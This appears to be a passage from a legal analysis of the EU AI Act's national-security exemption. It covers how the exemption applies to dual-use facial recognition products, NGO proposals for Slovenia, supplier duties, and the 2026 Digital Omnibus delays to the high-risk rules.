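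Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees this delay as the main weakness of Ekker's position. She told Maggiore and colleagues that in most cases oversight "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". She also said that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people, who may be unable to file a complaint or may not trust the authorities to take it seriously. Secret surveillance makes this worse because people cannot complain about a scan they don't know about.

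Ekker and van Brakel can both be right, because he is talking about what governments may lawfully do and she about whether anyone stops them in time. Her objection is weaker in countries where an intelligence service needs a warrant before it starts surveillance. The objection also applies to parts of the AI Act. Computer Weekly reports that, according to ECNL's assessment, civil-society organisations can file complaints on behalf of groups harmed by a credit-scoring system, but not on behalf of protesters whom police have scanned in the street.

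### The proposals for Slovenia

National governments could restore the advance checks that the exemption removes. The Act leaves national security to them, so the argument about EU competence does not rule out a national law. In November 2025, Danes je nov dan, a signatory of the September 2023 letter, published recommendations for Slovenia, which the EDRi article summarises. Slovenia's Council presidency had added national security to the draft exclusion four years earlier.

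Danes je nov dan wants the government to adopt a protocol that narrowly defines when AI use counts as national security and separates such use from criminal investigations. Of the group's proposals, this one addresses relabelling most directly, because officials would have to apply a written definition before using a system. The group also wants a public register of all public-sector AI systems, including those used for national security, and an internal monitoring system that can immediately suspend any AI system that violates fundamental rights.

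The other proposals concern police and migration authorities, which the Act already covers. Slovenia would adopt stricter rules for these authorities' high-risk systems, especially for remote biometric identification, and would not pass new laws that let criminal investigators avoid the Act's transparency duties. It would also set out in law how police get permission to identify people from recordings, and what happens if permission is refused.

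A security service would resist the public register most, because a target could learn what to avoid from even a short entry. A confidential register open to a parliamentary committee or a court would meet part of that objection, though the public would then have to trust the committee or court. A more basic limit of national rules is that they work best where the government is willing to bind itself, and the groups were most worried about governments that are not.

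## How the final text treats systems with both security and civilian uses

The final Article 2(3) is hard to apply when a company sells the same face-matching software to an intelligence service and to the police. Read alone, the word "exclusively" would put the whole product under the Act, while the phrase "in so far" would exempt only its national-security uses.

Recital 24 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) mostly resolves the conflict by separating the seller's duties from the user's. If a company markets a system for national security and for any other purpose, such as policing, it must make the system comply with the Act. The Act does not apply, however, when a security agency uses that system for national security.

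The recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Its drafting is also untidy. The first sentence omits the word "exclusively", and the last exempts a system sold for civilian or police purposes from the Act when someone uses it for national security. Read literally, the last sentence would free a vendor from the Act as soon as one intelligence service bought its product. That would contradict the rule on dual-use systems two sentences earlier, so the sentence presumably exempts only the agency's use.

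### Purpose and type of body

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) deal mainly with the bans in Article 5, but paragraphs 22 to 28 explain the national-security exemption. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In the Commission's view, the exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it. The Commission also cites road safety and the organisation of the courts as examples from the Court's case law of matters that are not national security.

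An intelligence service therefore has no general immunity from the Act. The European Commission repeated this in May 2026 in a second, still unfinished set of guidelines, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In some countries intelligence services also investigate crimes or help the police to do so. The high-risk rules for law enforcement can then apply to the software they use, but only if it is intended for that work. Having some police powers is not enough to trigger the rules.

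By the same logic, a police force acting exclusively for national security would in theory be exempt, but this is difficult to show in practice. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines law enforcement as activities carried out by law enforcement authorities, or on their behalf, to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, including protecting public security. Terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, so a police unit that scans a station for a bomber is also enforcing the criminal law, and its purpose is not exclusively national security. An intelligence service looking for the same bomber has a better claim to the exemption, because preventing crime is often not its legal task. The definition of law enforcement therefore means that the type of body still matters somewhat.

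### One facial recognition product in six situations

Suppose a company makes a program that compares faces on live video with a watchlist. The table shows who would have duties under the AI Act in six situations, according to the Commission's interpretation.

| Situation | The company | The user |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the program only to an intelligence service, for national security | Exempt | Exempt |
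| It sells the program to the service and to the police | Must comply | Police must comply; the service is exempt |
| The police borrow the service's exempt program to watch a protest | Exempt for the original sale | Police must comply |
| The service runs a compliant product live, for national security | Must comply | Exempt |
| A private contractor does the same for the service | Must comply | Exempt |
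| The service passes its matches to the police | Depends on what it sold the program for | Unsettled |

A company that sells its program only to an intelligence service has no duties under the Act, even if it developed the program on its own initiative and looked for a government buyer afterwards. ECNL asked in 2022 whether the exclusion would cover military products developed this way. The final wording suggests that it does, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the sale.

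Once the company also offers the program to the police, it can still sell the software, but the whole product has to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example. It would apply the same rule if the police and an intelligence service developed the program together, as long as they also intended it for police work. In either case, the intelligence service would have no duties as a deployer.

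Under recital 24, the Act applies when someone uses an exempt system for another purpose, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way has to make sure that it complies. Police who borrow a spy agency's program would have to check this before the scan, but they may have little documentation to check because the manufacturer never had to prepare it. The police might even have to take on the provider's duties themselves. Article 25 transfers those duties to an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and using a spy agency's program for police work seems to qualify. At a protest, the police would also have to satisfy Article 5.

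When the intelligence service runs a compliant product live for national security, that use is exempt. The service still benefits from the product's testing and documentation. But because the exemption covers use "with or without modification", the service could lower the score at which the program reports a match, which would flag more innocent people, without a new assessment. It also has no duty under the Act to follow the product's instructions on human oversight.

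The exemption also covers private contractors, but only for the work they do for an intelligence agency. The European Commission gives the example of a private operator that an agency has asked to run live facial recognition to gather intelligence. If the operator used the same cameras to look for shoplifters for a shopping centre, the Act would apply because that purpose is civilian.

### When the service passes matches to the police

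The guidelines do not settle what happens when the service scans a crowd and gives the police a name, which is the gap Korff identified.

The answer depends partly on who requested the scan. If the police requested it for a criminal investigation, the service was acting on their behalf, which the Act's definition of law enforcement covers. Article 5 should then apply as if the police had run the scan themselves. Otherwise a police force could avoid the ban by asking another agency for help.

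The Act is less clear about a security service that runs a scan to find a foreign agent and happens to recognise a burglar. The exempting sentence in Article 2(3) concerns the purpose for which a system is used and does not mention what happens to the results. A government could argue that the use ended once the service had its match. Digital-rights groups could reply that the scan was not exclusively for national security if its results ended up in a burglary case.

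Article 2(3) also exempts systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, but only if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption therefore doesn't cover a foreign system if police use one of its matches in a burglary case. The groups could argue that the same should hold for systems inside the EU. But the comparison probably helps governments more, because the legislature wrote a test for output into this exemption and left it out of the one for systems inside the EU. The governments' argument becomes much weaker if security services routinely pass matches to the police, because a service that regularly scans crowds for people it will report to the police has a police purpose from the start.

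The police may not be using an AI system when they receive the match. An officer who reads a name in a report is not a deployer. If the police put the name into their own profiling software, the Act covers that software but not the scan that produced the match. Recital 22 is a little firmer about results from foreign police and judicial authorities that cooperate with the EU. The European Commission notes that European authorities receiving such output remain accountable for using it in line with EU law. Recital 24 has no equivalent sentence about results from a country's own intelligence service.

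Data-protection law fills some of this gap. Vogiatzoglou argues that it still applies where personal data first came from a private company or the police, so it could cover a watchlist built from police photographs.

### How far this meets the groups' objection

In its March 2022 paper, ECNL called it "practically and legally impossible" to define in advance a technology that is exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, which police also ended up using in ordinary policing. ECNL wanted the Act's minimum rules to cover any AI system that someone could use for national security.

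The final text partly addresses the groups' concerns. A product sold for both national-security and civilian purposes must comply as a whole, so developers do not have to separate the two. If the police later use a product sold only for national security, the Act covers that use. These limits make the exemption much better than the unlimited one that some of the campaign's statements described. The Commission also treats the activities of Europol and Frontex as covered by the Act, as Korff had wanted.

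A product that could easily serve the police stays exempt as long as its maker sells it exclusively for national security. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so a vendor can do much to put its own product outside the Act. Providers must normally consider how customers might foreseeably misuse a high-risk system. ECNL was worried about this kind of misuse with Pegasus, but the duty applies only to products the Act already covers.

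The final text also does not require national-security claims to be checked in advance. Vogiatzoglou expects the Commission and national authorities to oversee the exemption until a case reaches the Court, and she warns that oversight may vary widely between countries. A market regulator could in principle question a vendor's national-security label, but only if it knew the product existed.

The groups were mainly concerned about security agencies' own use of AI, and the final text gives them almost nothing on this point. The think tank CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes military and national-security AI as "largely unregulated" under the Act. That description is fair for agencies' use of AI but less so for the products they buy, many of which will have to comply because their makers also want to sell to other customers.

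The final text only partly answers ECNL's question about peace-keeping and humanitarian missions. Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act, but it doesn't mention peace-keeping, and a mission can easily involve both.

### What suppliers have to do

A company that supplies both police and security agencies can legally sell them the same system, because Recital 24 lets a security agency use a product that complies with the Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks such companies will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies and one that does not. However, a second version makes sense only if the security agency wants something that the Act's product rules would prevent or delay.

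She is more convincing on the economics. She argues that developing AI solely for national security to avoid the Act may not be profitable, so much depends on what vendors decide to build. She cites Rosamund Powell of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, on the possibility that security agencies lack the money and capacity to develop such systems without industry. If so, they will often buy commercial products that already meet the Act's requirements, and the exemption would affect the quality of the software less than how agencies use it. This reasoning does not apply to large security services that can pay for their own tools, and outsiders are least likely to hear about those tools.

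Defence experts have made the opposite complaint, that the Act burdens suppliers too much. Nathaniel Greene, whom Vogiatzoglou also cites, has argued that the Act could hurt military innovation in Europe because useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and only later enters military systems. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, argues more broadly that rules written for civilian AI can add costs and risks for companies that also supply defence and security customers, even where the law formally exempts defence.

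The complaint is reasonable, but it is not really about the limits of the exemption. A company that sells facial recognition to the police has to comply with the Act whether or not an intelligence service is also a customer, and the security sale adds no duties. However, the exemption cannot protect a defence customer from the higher price or slower release of a product that its maker also developed for civilians. Exempting dual-use products altogether would solve that problem, but then any vendor could escape the Act by finding one security customer.

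A firm that starts in defence and later enters the civilian market has to document and assess a product it has already finished. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) is concerned that such products will reach civilians without the Act's safeguards. Recital 24 closes this gap in principle, since the Act applies as soon as a system's purpose changes. In practice, someone has to notice the change, and it may be difficult to reconstruct how a developer trained and tested the system years earlier.

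### The law in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act has no changes to Article 2(3), so the exemption still reads as it did in 2024.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, policing and migration, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

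The delay matters for dual-use products because provider duties are the main thing the groups gained from the word "exclusively". A company that sells live facial recognition to both police and an intelligence service does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. For now, the Act's main limit on such a product is the ban on live use by police, which has applied since 2 February 2025.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would support the above reading of dual-use products, but they are not final. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the consultation was due to close on 23 June 2026 and that the final version should come before the high-risk rules apply. The final guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects market regulators to use them as a benchmark.

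It is also unclear whether the exemption covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, whose providers have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". On this wording, an intelligence service's analysis tool can be exempt while the company that placed the underlying model on the EU market must still meet its duties as a model provider. A government could argue that Article 2(3) also protects its competence over national security in general, and that this should cover a model made only for its intelligence services. For models sold commercially, the argument from the wording is stronger than this one, but no court has ruled on it.

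There is little sign so far that authorities enforce the bans in Article 5. Penalties have been available since August 2025, and enforcement of most of the Act began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes them as covering AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament timeline mentions no case in which an authority has punished a banned practice. This is weak evidence, because a timeline is not a register of cases, but it fits the lack of action over Hungary's use of facial recognition. If regulators do not enforce Article 5 against the police, to whom it plainly applies, they are unlikely to look for intelligence services that have stretched the exemption.
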